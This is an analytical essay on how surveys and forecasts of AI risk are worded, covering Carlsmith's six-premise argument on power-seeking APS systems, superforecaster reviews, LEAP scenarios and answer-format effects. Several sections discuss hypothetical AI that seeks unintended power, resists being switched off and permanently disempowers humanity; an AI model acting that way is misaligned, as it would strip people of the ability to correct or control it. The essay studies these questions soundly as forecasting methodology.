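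Forecast dates for particular mathematical tasks have turned out badly wrong. In 2023, ESPAI respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, according to VentureBeat, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and that mathematicians had used AI to solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

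ESPAI's wording for the harder milestone requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", so on a strict reading Alpöge's help might disqualify the proof. He says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. Even so, people who expected this ability around 2050 can hardly have expected anything so close to it by 2026.

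Progress on ordinary paid work has been fast too, but from a much lower base. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. So in the month of the Riemann proof, the best agent still failed most of the projects. A lack of robots can't be the reason, because freelancers do this work on a computer.

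Part of the explanation may be that a project counts only if all of it is good enough. If a project has ten tasks and an agent gets each one right 91.5% of the time, it will complete about 41% of projects. That agent would meet a threshold of 90% of tasks but not one of 90% of projects.

Mathematical ability may also be a poor guide to other abilities. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that AI will solve the hardest problems while struggling to plan a wedding. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, who treated one very hard task as a sign of general capability when he called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

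A one-line threshold works best if AI's abilities rise together, because respondents can then infer roughly how capable the AI is overall. If they rise unevenly, "every task" describes only the AI's weakest skill. By the time AI can do the last task, it may be far better than people at most of the others, and each respondent has to guess how much better.

The wording "more than 90% of tasks" doesn't specify which tasks the machine can't do, so respondents have to guess. A machine that fails only at manual tasks could still be superb at hacking and strategy, while one that fails at long-range planning and original research might be good at nearly everything except what a takeover requires. Two respondents could therefore agree exactly on what 90% means but give very different risk estimates because they picture different machines.

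Readers can also come to imagine HLMI differently even when its definition stays the same. ESPAI used one definition in 2016, 2022 and 2023, when respondents could easily imagine machines mastering office work first and great mathematics last. Someone who reads that definition now has seen AI help prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably finish a freelancer's job.

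## Naming properties or describing scenarios instead of a level

A threshold such as "90% of tasks" specifies how much work AI can do, but not which skills it has or whether it pursues goals of its own. Question writers have tried to cover these by listing the properties that would make a system dangerous or by describing in detail what AI can do in some future year.

### APS systems and the six premises

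Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists three properties. He wrote the report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk, and he calls a system with all three an APS system:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
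- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power, for example what would happen if people tried to switch it off.

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a planner under this definition, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner if it isn't using the plan to pursue an objective. Several specialised programs working together can count as one APS system.

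An APS system needs far fewer skills than HLMI, which must do every task. But an APS system has to beat the best humans at the tasks it does and be able to plan, which the HLMI definition doesn't mention. In principle, a large collection of specialised machines could do every job in the economy without any of them making plans that take power into account. Carlsmith set his capability threshold low on purpose, accepting that it would include some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He says he hasn't heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

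His argument for catastrophe has six premises. The percentages are his own probabilities, each given that all the earlier premises are true.

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
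4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Because each probability is conditional on the ones before it, multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

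$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5.1\%$$

Carlsmith reported this as about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures cover only one route to disaster and leave out others, such as people deliberately using AI to build a weapon. Someone who agreed with him on every premise could therefore give a higher answer to ESPAI's general extinction question, which covers all routes.

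### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report and estimate the same probabilities. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they first worked alone, reading the report and filling in a survey. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters added forecasts. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

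The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's original numbers. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the entries in the last column add up to the total gap between the two products.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | log₁₀ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.05 |
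| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | +0.41 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | +0.90 |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | +0.38 |
| Product of all six | 5.1% | 0.21% | 24.6 | +1.39 |

The capability premise slightly narrows the gap between the two products (−0.09 out of 1.39, or −6%), because the superforecasters thought APS systems more likely than Carlsmith did. If they had adopted his 65%, the gap would have grown from 25-fold to 30-fold. Premise 5 alone accounts for 65% of the actual gap.

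Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree through premise 4. His estimates imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and theirs imply about 10%. They disagree about whether people would then regain control, and about whether a permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe (premise 6). Carlsmith regards the second question as largely one of ethics, so two people could expect the same events and still answer it differently.

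The product of the superforecasters' medians is 0.21%, but their median for all six premises together was 1%. The median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the last gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. The three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so their median is 9%. This happens when people are optimistic for different reasons, with some doubting premise 4 and others doubting premise 5.

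Another possible reason is that people give a different number when they estimate the overall probability directly than when they multiply separate estimates. In a long chain of premises, they may forget to assume that all the earlier ones are true, or may avoid probabilities close to 100%. Both mistakes make the product too low. The survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their estimates differed from the probability they would have given directly.

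The final answers, 5% and 1%, therefore differ fivefold, but the logarithms divide up a gap about five times as large as that. The proportions in the last column are thus only a rough guide to why the final answers differ. But the sign of the first entry matters more than its size. If a group thinks APS systems are more likely than Carlsmith does, expecting less capable AI can hardly be why its total is lower.

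The disagreement would widen slightly if both sides assumed that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, which is premise 1. By construction, all the risk in the question depends on that premise, so each side's conditional estimate is its overall estimate divided by the probability it gives premise 1. That is 5% / 65%, or about 8%, for Carlsmith, and roughly 1% / 80%, or 1.3%, for the superforecasters, so the gap grows from about fivefold to about sixfold.

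Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about AGI, and they gave it a 40% chance by 2070, half the probability they gave to APS systems by the same date. The two answers are compatible if AGI is the more demanding standard, though Carlsmith leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large difference. Assuming AGI by 2070, the group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 6% by 2200. On the same assumption and deadline, superforecasters in the XPT's follow-up survey gave 3% for extinction. Good Judgment's 6% is well above the 1.3% for APS systems, but the stated capability level may not explain all of the difference, because the AGI question also allowed 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen.

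A list of properties also did not ensure that everyone imagined the same system. One superforecaster with AI expertise gave two forecasts, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". The two forecasts distorted the median in the published spreadsheet of individual answers, so Carlsmith averaged them.

### Whether capable AI would seek power

The three APS properties don't include seeking power. An APS system understands what power could do for it, and premises 3 and 4 concern whether it seeks power that nobody meant it to have. Carlsmith thinks many such systems would have a reason to, because power helps with almost any objective. That claim is disputed, and most AI researchers seem unconvinced that AI systems will seek power soon. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain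 power" was the only one with a median answer below even odds.

The low median may partly reflect the date. Respondents in the same round gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, so many were probably judging AI less capable than HLMI. But the phrase also covers power that the system's owner wanted, such as market share for a company, which makes the low median more surprising.

If a question specifies only capability, each respondent has to estimate whether the system would seek power. Suppose two researchers agree that HLMI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it sought power and none if it didn't. One thinks there is a 25% chance that it would seek power, and the other thinks 75%. They would then put the risk from HLMI at 5% and 15%, respectively. Because they already agree about what HLMI can do, a more precise capability threshold wouldn't bring their answers closer. If the question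 asked them to assume that HLMI seeks power, both would answer 20%.

A question that assumes very capable AI will seek power leaves out much of what the survey was meant to find out, because whether it will is one of the main disagreements about AI risk. Survey designers can avoid this problem by asking separately for the probability of power-seeking and the risk given power-seeking, which Carlsmith's premises also treat separately.

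### Three scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute has taken the other approach, describing what AI can do instead of defining it. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the first three waves, with 339 experts. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. These are some of the tasks it lists:

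| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Fast improvements to solar cells or fusion reactors, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance programming | About half of jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer is better |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Can replace nearly the whole team | No human is better |
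| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Self-driving cars | Can't yet drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

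The instructions tell panelists to consider what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A task counts if the computing costs no more than a suitable professional would earn in the same time and the AI is typically at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living.

The Institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches the progress made by then, because no authority will announce which one came true. The panel's vote will let the Institute score forecasts and reward accuracy. In 2025 it asked panelists to predict the result of that vote. On average, experts predicted that 28% of the panel would choose slow progress and 23% rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate.

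A predicted vote share is easily mistaken for a probability. If $s_w$ is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in a possible world $w$, a forecaster who reports the share they expect on average will answer

$$E[s] = \sum_w P(w)\, s_w$$

The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" equals the probability of rapid progress only if the vote is always unanimous. Take two invented panelists, Gita and Hugo. Gita is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Hugo thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 23%, but the chance that "rapid" gets the most votes is zero according to Gita and 23% according to Hugo.

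### Bouchard's criticism

The report, published in November 2025, presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and the Institute's public summary left out "most closely". In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected first to the choice of scenarios. Panelists had only three options, and the slowest described, in Bouchard's view, "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Someone who expected AI to stall had no option that fitted, and calling so much progress "slow" might lead people to expect more. Bouchard later pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect robots that could do household chores until mid-2032, although the slow scenario includes simple ones by the end of 2030.

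Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute, replied that the slow-progress scenario would still be the best match even if AI fell short of it. He added that if panelists had considered the scenario very demanding, they would also have expected most of the panel to choose it, but the average prediction was only 28%. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a framing effect from one version of a question. He argued that if the figure had been 95%, defenders could have claimed just as easily that the framing hadn't influenced panelists.

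Tereick is right that the question has a place for people who expect little progress. But the answers can't show whether the choice of scenarios raised the other shares. They also can't distinguish panelists who expect AI to stop improving from those who expect exactly the slow scenario, and these two groups might see very different risks. Giving a random half of the panel an additional option, "little progress since 2025", would help with both problems.

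Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, agreed that the Institute should have kept the words "best matching" whenever it presented the result, and accepted that framing could have affected the answers. Murphy defended the short list of scenarios, saying that more would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful. The Institute had tested versions with a section on current capabilities but left it out of the final survey. Murphy added that other LEAP questions allow for a wider range of futures.

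A week after the original post, Bouchard raised a problem with forecasting vote shares, using the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so a forecaster who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might reasonably answer 100%. Murphy had defended calling the LEAP result a probability that reality would best match a scenario. That works if "best match" means the choice of a panelist picked at random in 2030, because the chance that this person chooses "rapid" equals the expected vote share, but few readers would take it that way. By 2 December the Institute had changed both the report and the summary, which now give 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario.

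### What the scenarios leave open

The new wording describes the answers correctly, but panelists may still have imagined different kinds of AI. According to Murphy, some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025. Bouchard read the same text as a description of something close to AGI.

One cause may be that the scenarios don't make clear whether their tasks are examples or a complete list. Bouchard suggests that if a scenario says AI can write a song, load a dishwasher and plan a holiday, some readers will assume it can do only those things, while others will assume it can do thousands of similar ones. Tereick, for instance, took the slow scenario to mean that AI could do some of the tasks in the jobs mentioned, without replacing the workers. The reading makes a large difference to risk, because an AI limited to the tasks listed in the rapid scenario could write novels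 and do engineering brilliantly, while one with thousands of comparable skills could probably also hack computer systems just as well.

Reliability is another cause. Under the instructions, what counts as reliable depends on the context but "typically" means as reliable as a professional. A reader might accept a 95% success rate from software but not from a human travel agent, who would be booking one family in twenty into the wrong hotel. Someone who counts a task as done when AI usually succeeds will think the slow scenario has nearly arrived, while someone who insists on 99.9% reliability will think it is far away.

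Progress may also be uneven. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI-assisted mathematics is already well beyond the slow scenario, given the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude. If household robots are still clumsy in 2030, each panelist will have to decide how much the progress in mathematics makes up for that. Panelists are told that some abilities may advance faster than others and that they should choose the best match "in sum", but the instructions include no suggested weights.

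LEAP has since used a threshold as well, asking in the spring of 2026 when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote to the same article summarises the definition as outperforming "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which is a higher standard.

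### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The first LEAP report had no question about catastrophe, but the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did. It used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions and asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

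| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

This is among the clearest evidence that describing more capable AI can raise risk estimates a great deal, because the outcome and the deadlines stay the same across the scenarios. Each scenario also has a date, unlike ESPAI's assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, that risk was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of it to AI, compared with 30% in the slow scenario.

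The scenarios only fix what AI can do in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could still overtake people at everything in 2045, and the 2% must include that possibility. The fivefold difference for 2100 is therefore mostly about how early and how fast AI advances, which is how panelists explained it. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Only the 2030 estimates cover a period before AI could move beyond the scenarios, and those probabilities are so small that their ratio means little.

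If panelists considered the two scenarios side by side, the contrast could also have exaggerated the difference between their forecasts, as it may have done when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about a series of thresholds. Any such effect wasn't equally large for every question. The median expert expected reported US cybercrime losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion, about 50% more, after rapid progress.

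Combining these estimates with the earlier vote shares to get an overall risk means treating the shares as probabilities. There is no published estimate for moderate progress, but if it lies between 2% and 10%, weighting the scenarios by 28%, 49% and 23% gives a risk by 2100 of between 3.8% and 7.8%. The 23% weight for the rapid scenario is right for Hugo, who expects either unmistakable rapid progress or none. Gita is certain of something in between, so neither the moderate estimate nor the rapid one applies to the world she expects.

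None of the three scenarios mentions hacking, weapons or whether the AI has its own aims. In the rapid one, AI agents run a publishing company and a film studio as well as highly competent chief executives would, so they can clearly plan, but panelists have to decide whether such agents would ever resist being switched off. Many of the dangers panelists had in mind don't require such resistance. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure. Estimates from the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises implied only about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI. The 10% risk of catastrophe after rapid progress could come from power-seeking AI, people misusing obedient AI, or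 both, and panelists who gave the same number may have had different mixtures in mind.

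## Answer formats and prompts: wording effects unrelated to capability

LEAP's experts gave a five times higher risk of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Whether that is a large effect depends partly on how much people's answers change when the AI described stays the same and only the answer format differs.

### Filling in years or probabilities

ESPAI's two formats for timing questions should produce the same dates. Suppose a researcher, Iris, thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of being feasible within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 50% within 40. In the fixed-years format, she sees those three periods and fills in 10%, 25% and 50%. In the fixed-probabilities format, she sees 10%, 50% and 90%, and fills in 10 years, 40 years and perhaps 120. Her answers in both formats give HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible within 40 years.

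Actual respondents are less consistent than Iris. Grace and colleagues found later dates in the fixed-years format in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, that format put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the other format put it 17 years away. Adamczewski's raw answers show the same mismatch, so it doesn't come from the curve fitting. People who filled in years typically put a 50% chance 20 years away, while people who filled in probabilities gave a median of 30% for 20 years.

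Grace and colleagues don't explain the effect. One possibility is that people have only a vague sense of "some decades away, hard to say". They can express that doubt as a low probability when asked about 10 years, but when asked for the year the chance reaches 50%, they have to name a year, and they pick a round number they can imagine.

The answer format changes the forecast time to HLMI by a factor of two. In the same survey, the forecast time to full automation of labor was about 3.9 times as long as the time to HLMI, which is roughly the format effect applied twice. The format can't cause that gap, because AI Impacts combines both formats in each published date. It also doesn't undermine comparisons between years, since even the later of the two 2023 dates was closer than the combined forecast from 2022.

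*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also splits respondents between the two formats. Its fixed-date version starts with a short guide to what 0%, 50%, 100%, and values above or below 50% mean. The guide is enough for answering whether something will probably happen, but it doesn't help someone who thinks an event is very unlikely choose between 5%, 0.1% and one in a million.

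### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found out how much the answer format can matter when it surveyed 912 college graduates. They first answered the XPT's extinction questions in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample read ten examples of events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

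| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some later accounts pair the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, which mixes up the two questions.

Taken literally, the second set of answers implies that human extinction this century, from any cause, is less likely than a given baby becoming president. Probably few people believe that and also think the chance is 5%. AI's share of the total risk was similar in both sets of medians, at two-fifths in the first and half in the second. Respondents may have had some sense of how AI compares with other dangers, but little idea of how large any of them is.

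The Institute changed the format and added the examples together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The "1 in X" format probably lowers answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", so someone who wants to express slight worry would choose a smaller probability when writing odds. Adding another zero to X is also easy, whereas going below 1% requires decimals. But these effects seem small compared with a factor of 600,000.

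Ezra Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris gives more direct evidence about the examples. He says the Institute went back to the public with a list that left out the rarest events, and several people chose the lowest odds that remained. They apparently meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", so their number depended on where the list stopped. Being asked a second time may also have affected their answers, if they took the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

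Readers disagreed about the cause in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. One expected odds to produce low answers even with few examples, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. Another thought a list of very rare events would have a larger effect. To settle this, the Institute would need to randomly assign people to four groups (percentages or odds, each with or without the examples) and ask each person only once.

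As of September 2024, the Institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker in these groups because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but added that even an effect far weaker than the one seen in the public could lower expert estimates by a factor of 10,000.

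### Does ESPAI's 5% mean 5%?

Katja Grace answers this worry in AI Impacts' FAQ, with several reasons for thinking that researchers who write 5% don't mean something tiny.

She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. This is convincing for people who have a real guess, but the college graduates seem not to have had one, and some of them probably did go from 5% to almost zero. At most half can have answered below 5% the first time, and at least half answered 1 in 15 million or less the second time. If the same people answered both times, and a fair number of them first wrote exactly 5%, some who first wrote 5% or more must have written a tiny number the second time.

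Grace also asks whether 10% would mean less than 2% if 5% means almost zero, and what 50% would then mean. If every answer below 10% to the 2023 general extinction question really meant zero, the median would fall to zero, because 53% of respondents gave such answers. But those answers contributed less than 5.3 points to the mean of 16.2%, so the mean would still be about 11%. It would fall close to zero only if people who wrote 20% or 50% also meant almost zero.

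A few of them might have. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. Asked if that meant zero, she said maybe 15%. (An answer of 50% can also just mean "I don't know", in which case the person's considered estimate could be lower or higher.)

Grace also says that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the huge drop only once, and that the lower answers might be no more reliable than the usual ones. The responses of people who picked the lowest odds on the list support her point about reliability. Examples can improve an answer, though. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, which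 is closer to the correct answer of around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but it shows how researchers can test formats on rare events with known frequencies, although they can't check extinction forecasts this way. The Institute was running such an experiment in 2024, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts than others.

Her last argument is that if careful thought led people to much lower numbers, ESPAI respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines should give lower estimates than the rest. Their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. But people who find AI frightening will tend to think about it more, which could hide a fall in individual estimates caused by careful thought.

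The XPT is a better test because it followed the same forecasters for months. According to Karger, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in their first, private forecasts to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Many experts dropped out, and Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. But months of thinking and arguing at most halved the experts' estimate, a much smaller change than the list of rare events made to the public's.

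So it seems unlikely that the typical AI researcher who writes 5% means one in a million. A smaller error is much harder to rule out. The same researcher might have written 1% after reading a few examples, and none of Grace's arguments shows otherwise.

### Earlier forecasts as anchors

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, could also have raised estimates. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed earlier forecasts and surveys. Four of the seven figures were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median was 3%, and one critic of the tournament doubts that its closeness to these figures is a coincidence. A participant who gave 22% suspected instead that others took the 10% as the pessimists' position and didn't want to look more extreme.

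The superforecasters had access to the same list, but their final median was 0.38%, less than a tenth of the list's most common figure, 5%. If the list pulled everyone towards 5%, it raised the superforecasters' estimates and narrowed the gap between the two groups, so it can't explain why the gap was so large.

Many experts probably knew the listed estimates, and the arguments behind them, before the tournament began, which may be why their forecasts were near 5%. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and several of the estimates came from people close to that movement. Without a comparison group that never saw the list, the first private forecasts can't show whether the list itself had an effect.

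The listed numbers were also estimates of different things. Carlsmith's 5% was for APS systems taking power from humanity by 2070. The philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 was for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction. A forecaster who stayed close to either figure was answering a question that named only "artificial intelligence" with an estimate for one kind of AI or one kind of outcome.

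Anchoring of this kind is less likely to explain ESPAI's 5%. The invitation links to past surveys, but Grace says the linked pages don't draw attention to extinction.

### What researchers worry about unprompted

Some researchers think surveys shouldn't ask for probabilities of catastrophe at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such questions hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. Their survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk.

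In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk got 3.4%, but the team counted three closely related worries separately, namely alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The percentages for all topics add up to about 137%, so some answers must count under more than one topic. The share that mentioned existential risk or any of the three related worries is somewhere between 4% and 10.4%. Malicious use could also include some fears of extinction, for example from an engineered virus, though few respondents described a specific case.

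AI Impacts reports that the response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of completed surveys. AI Impacts has an interest in this comparison, but with a 4% response rate, the people who answered could differ a lot from those who didn't.

Even with perfect samples, the 3% would not contradict ESPAI, where 47% of respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Suppose a researcher, Jonas, gives extinction a 10% chance and is certain that AI-made misinformation is already doing damage. Asked for his greatest worry, he may well say misinformation, which would put him in the 97% in one survey and the 47% in the other. Someone else might give extinction a 1% chance and still name it because so much is at stake. An open question that allows one answer identifies people's greatest worry but doesn't measure how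 likely they think other outcomes are.

Asking for a probability produces a number even from people who didn't have one in mind. ESPAI respondents can say that they had previously thought "very little" about smarter-than-human machines, with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". Those who chose this answer or "a little" gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. An estimate of 5% made up on the spot therefore looks the same in the results as one reached after years of work on the subject.

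Respondents to the two surveys also had different kinds of AI in mind. ESPAI asks about future AI, while the open question just says "AI", and Karanam found that people mostly wrote about today's systems and how others use them. A researcher thinking of a chatbot has little reason to name extinction, even if they might name it when asked about a machine that can do every task.

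## How much of the spread in risk estimates wording explains

ESPAI's 2023 round randomly assigned each researcher one of three extinction questions, which makes it possible to separate the variation between wordings from the variation among people who read the same wording. If wording were the main cause of disagreement, answers would differ much more between the three groups than within them.

### Different wordings, similar people

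The variance of a set of answers is their average squared distance from the mean. It splits exactly into variation between groups, which depends on how far each group's mean is from the overall mean, and variation within groups, which depends on how far individual answers are from their own group's mean. Grace and colleagues publish each group's size, mean and standard deviation (SD) but not this split, so the calculation below is our own.

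The overall mean, weighted by group size, is

$$\frac{1321 \times 16.2 + 661 \times 19.4 + 655 \times 14.4}{2637} \approx 16.555$$

A group of *n* people adds *n* × (group mean − 16.555)² to the variation between wordings and (*n* − 1) × SD² to the variation within them.

| Question | Answers | Mean | SD | Between wordings | Within wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 170 | 698,280 |
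| Loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 5,350 | 446,160 |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 3,040 | 322,320 |
| Total | 2,637 | | | 8,560 | 1,466,760 |

The share that lies between wordings is

$$\frac{8560}{8560 + 1466760} \approx 0.58\%$$

More than 99% of the variance is among people who read the same question. If the three groups had the same mean, the standard deviation of all the answers would fall from 23.65 to 23.58 points.

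Wording still has an effect. If it made no difference, random assignment would produce gaps this large about one time in 2,000. The survey has enough respondents to detect the five-point gap between the loss-of-control and hundred-year questions, since the mean of 661 answers has a standard error of about one point. Individual answers vary by far more than five points, so knowing which question a researcher read barely helps predict their estimate.

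The 2022 round used only two of these wordings and had 311 answers. By the same calculation, wording explains 1.0% of the spread in that year's estimates, although chance alone would produce about 0.3% in a sample that small.

A simple formula shows how strong a wording effect would have to be to explain most of the disagreement. For two groups of equal size, with the same SD *s* and means *d* points apart,

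$$\text{share between groups} = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4s^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 23 points within each wording, two wordings' means would have to be 46 points apart for wording to explain half the variance. The widest gap among ESPAI's four questions on extreme outcomes is 10.4 points, between means of 9% for HLMI and 19.4% for loss of control, which would explain about 5% of the variance.

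These figures apply only to wordings that AI Impacts has tried. None of its three extinction questions includes a capability level, so the 0.58% doesn't measure the effect of stating one. LEAP's scenarios give a rough idea of that effect. Its experts' median risk by 2100 was 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. If two random groups had means eight points apart and an SD of 23, the scenario would account for about 3% of the variance. Typical risk can therefore differ fivefold between scenarios even when estimates differ far more among people who read the same scenario.

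A change from 1% to one in a million barely affects the mean or the variance in percentage points. The public's median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the format changed and examples were added, so some wordings could matter far more on a logarithmic scale. ESPAI's data are public, so anyone could redo the calculation with logarithms, but they would first have to decide how to treat answers of 0%, which have no logarithm.

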